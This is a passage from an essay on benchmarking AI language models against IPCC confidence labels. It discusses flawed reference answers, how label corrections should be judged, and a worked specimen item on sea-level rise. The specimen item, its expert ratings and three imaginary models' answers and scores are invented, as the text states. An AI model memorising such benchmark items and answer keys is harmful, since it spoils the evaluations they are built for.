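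Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale. Their physicists attributed 308 apparent errors to one of three causes:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| A grading mistake, such as rejecting an equivalent formula | 95 | 31% |
| A real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions where the grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table doesn't show how common flaws are in physics benchmarks generally. CMT-Benchmark gives a better idea, because the auditors checked all 50 of its questions. They repaired 29 and removed one. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

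These proportions probably don't apply to the IPCC. Many more people review an assessment than check a typical benchmark question. Physicists can also show that an answer is wrong by deriving it again, but nobody can derive a rating of "medium confidence". A second group of climate scientists can find a misquoted study or a wrong date, but if they simply prefer "high", that is another opinion and doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

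As with medical tests, experts should also recheck a sample of the cases in which the model and the label agree. Suppose a model confidently disagrees with 60 of 300 labels. Reviewers check all 60 and find that 15 of the labels are indefensible. They also check a random 60 of the other 240 and find three more. Each case in that sample stands for four, so the estimated number of bad labels is

15 + 3 × 4 = 27, or 9% of the total.

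This review would give a first estimate of how often IPCC labels are wrong. With three reviewers per case, it would take 360 reviews. The reviewers shouldn't know which rating came from the IPCC and which from the model, because knowing the source could sway them.

### The burden of proof

One objection is that people can use doubts about the reference to excuse any mistake. A company whose model did badly could blame the labels. People who want to dismiss climate science could cite a benchmark's corrections as proof that the IPCC is unreliable. A model that confidently repeats a false claim could also be mistaken for one that is right to disagree with the consensus.

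Asking separate questions reduces this danger. A model that tells users the IPCC has "low confidence" in a finding that it rated "very high" has misreported a public document, regardless of how cautious the IPCC's authors were. Designers can also set the rules for correcting labels in advance, apply each correction to every model, and publish the original scores next to the corrected ones, as Ansari and colleagues did. The rules should allow corrections in both directions.

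Refusing to correct labels would also spread misinformation in some cases. A benchmark that kept "very high" as the right answer on the Himalayan glaciers would train or select models to repeat a claim the IPCC has withdrawn.

The evidence required should depend on the claim. The IPCC's label is enough to show that a model disagrees with the IPCC. A claim that the model is overconfident should be backed by outcomes, or at least by a panel of independent experts if the claim is about judging the evidence. A claim that the model is right and the IPCC is wrong should require the strongest evidence, because hundreds of specialists reviewed the literature and explained their findings in public. Until someone provides that evidence, the label should stay in the benchmark, and the result should count as a disagreement.

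Outcomes are the best evidence against a label, if the researchers chose the claims before they knew the results. A documented mistake, such as a misquoted source, should also be enough to overturn one. Major studies published after the report's cutoff can justify a new label, but they don't show that the old one was unreasonable at the time. Ratings from independent experts carry some weight, and more if the experts didn't know which answer was the IPCC's.

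A model's persuasive explanation shouldn't count by itself as evidence that the reference is wrong, because models can also write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Agreement among several models adds little when they share training data and errors. The IPCC's past under-prediction of ice loss isn't enough to show that its claims about rainfall or crops are wrong.

A model that disagrees with an assessment serves ordinary users most safely by giving the assessment's rating alongside its own and explaining the difference. The user can then decide which rating to trust. This behaviour is compatible with both companies' documents, and researchers could score it directly.

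### A specimen item

The table shows a possible benchmark item. Its claim uses the Fifth Assessment's medium-emissions projection of 3.8 ± 0.6 mm a year, as Wang and colleagues calculated it. The expert ratings are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Global mean sea level will rise by an average of 3.2 to 4.4 mm a year from 2007 to 2018. |
| Opposite claim | The average rise will be outside that range. |
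| Source | IPCC Fifth Assessment, Working Group I, 2013 |
| Printed label | Medium confidence; range "likely" (at least 66%) |
| Research cutoff | Early 2013 |
| Later labels | Sixth Assessment, 2021: medium confidence for the main projections, low confidence for those that add poorly understood ice processes |
| Topic and direction | Sea level; a range, so neither alarming nor reassuring |
| Expert ratings of the evidence | 1 low, 4 medium, 4 high, 1 very high |
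| Rule for settling the claim | True if the central trends of at least three of four measurement series fall in the range, after removal of natural variability |
| Outcome | True; the trends were 3.7, 3.7, 3.8 and 4.0 mm a year |
| Suitable models | Those with training text that ends in December 2013 |
| Web search | Blocked |
| Expert review | None yet |

The training date is a compromise. By December 2013 the report was out, so a model could have learned its label, but seven of the twelve years had also passed, which makes the forecast easier than it was when the report was written.

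Three imaginary models answer four questions in separate conversations: what confidence level the IPCC gave the projection, how strong the evidence is, how likely the claim is, and how likely the opposite claim is.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's confidence level | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Strength of the evidence | Medium | High | Low |
| Chance of the claim | 70% | 95% | 30% |
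| Chance of the opposite claim | 30% | 25% | 70% |
| **Score for reporting** | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **Penalty against the experts** | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| **Brier score, average of both claims** | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Model C's answers stay close to the report and score well on every measure. Model D states the IPCC's conclusion correctly but rates the evidence as stronger, and it makes the best forecast. A test that compared its "high" rating with the report's printed label would have marked it as overconfident. Model E misstates the report and predicts that sea level will be outside the projected range, perhaps because its training data included a lot about melting ice.

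Model D's two probabilities add up to 120%, which suggests that it overestimates the probability of whatever statement it is given. Dividing both by 1.2 gives 79% and 21% and raises the Brier score to 0.04, which is still better than Model C's. The IPCC's "likely" corresponds to a Brier score between 0 and 0.12 on this claim.

One item isn't enough to tell which model is better calibrated. If the sea had instead risen by 4.6 mm a year, Model E would have had the best Brier score, at 0.09, followed by Model C at 0.49 and Model D at 0.73.
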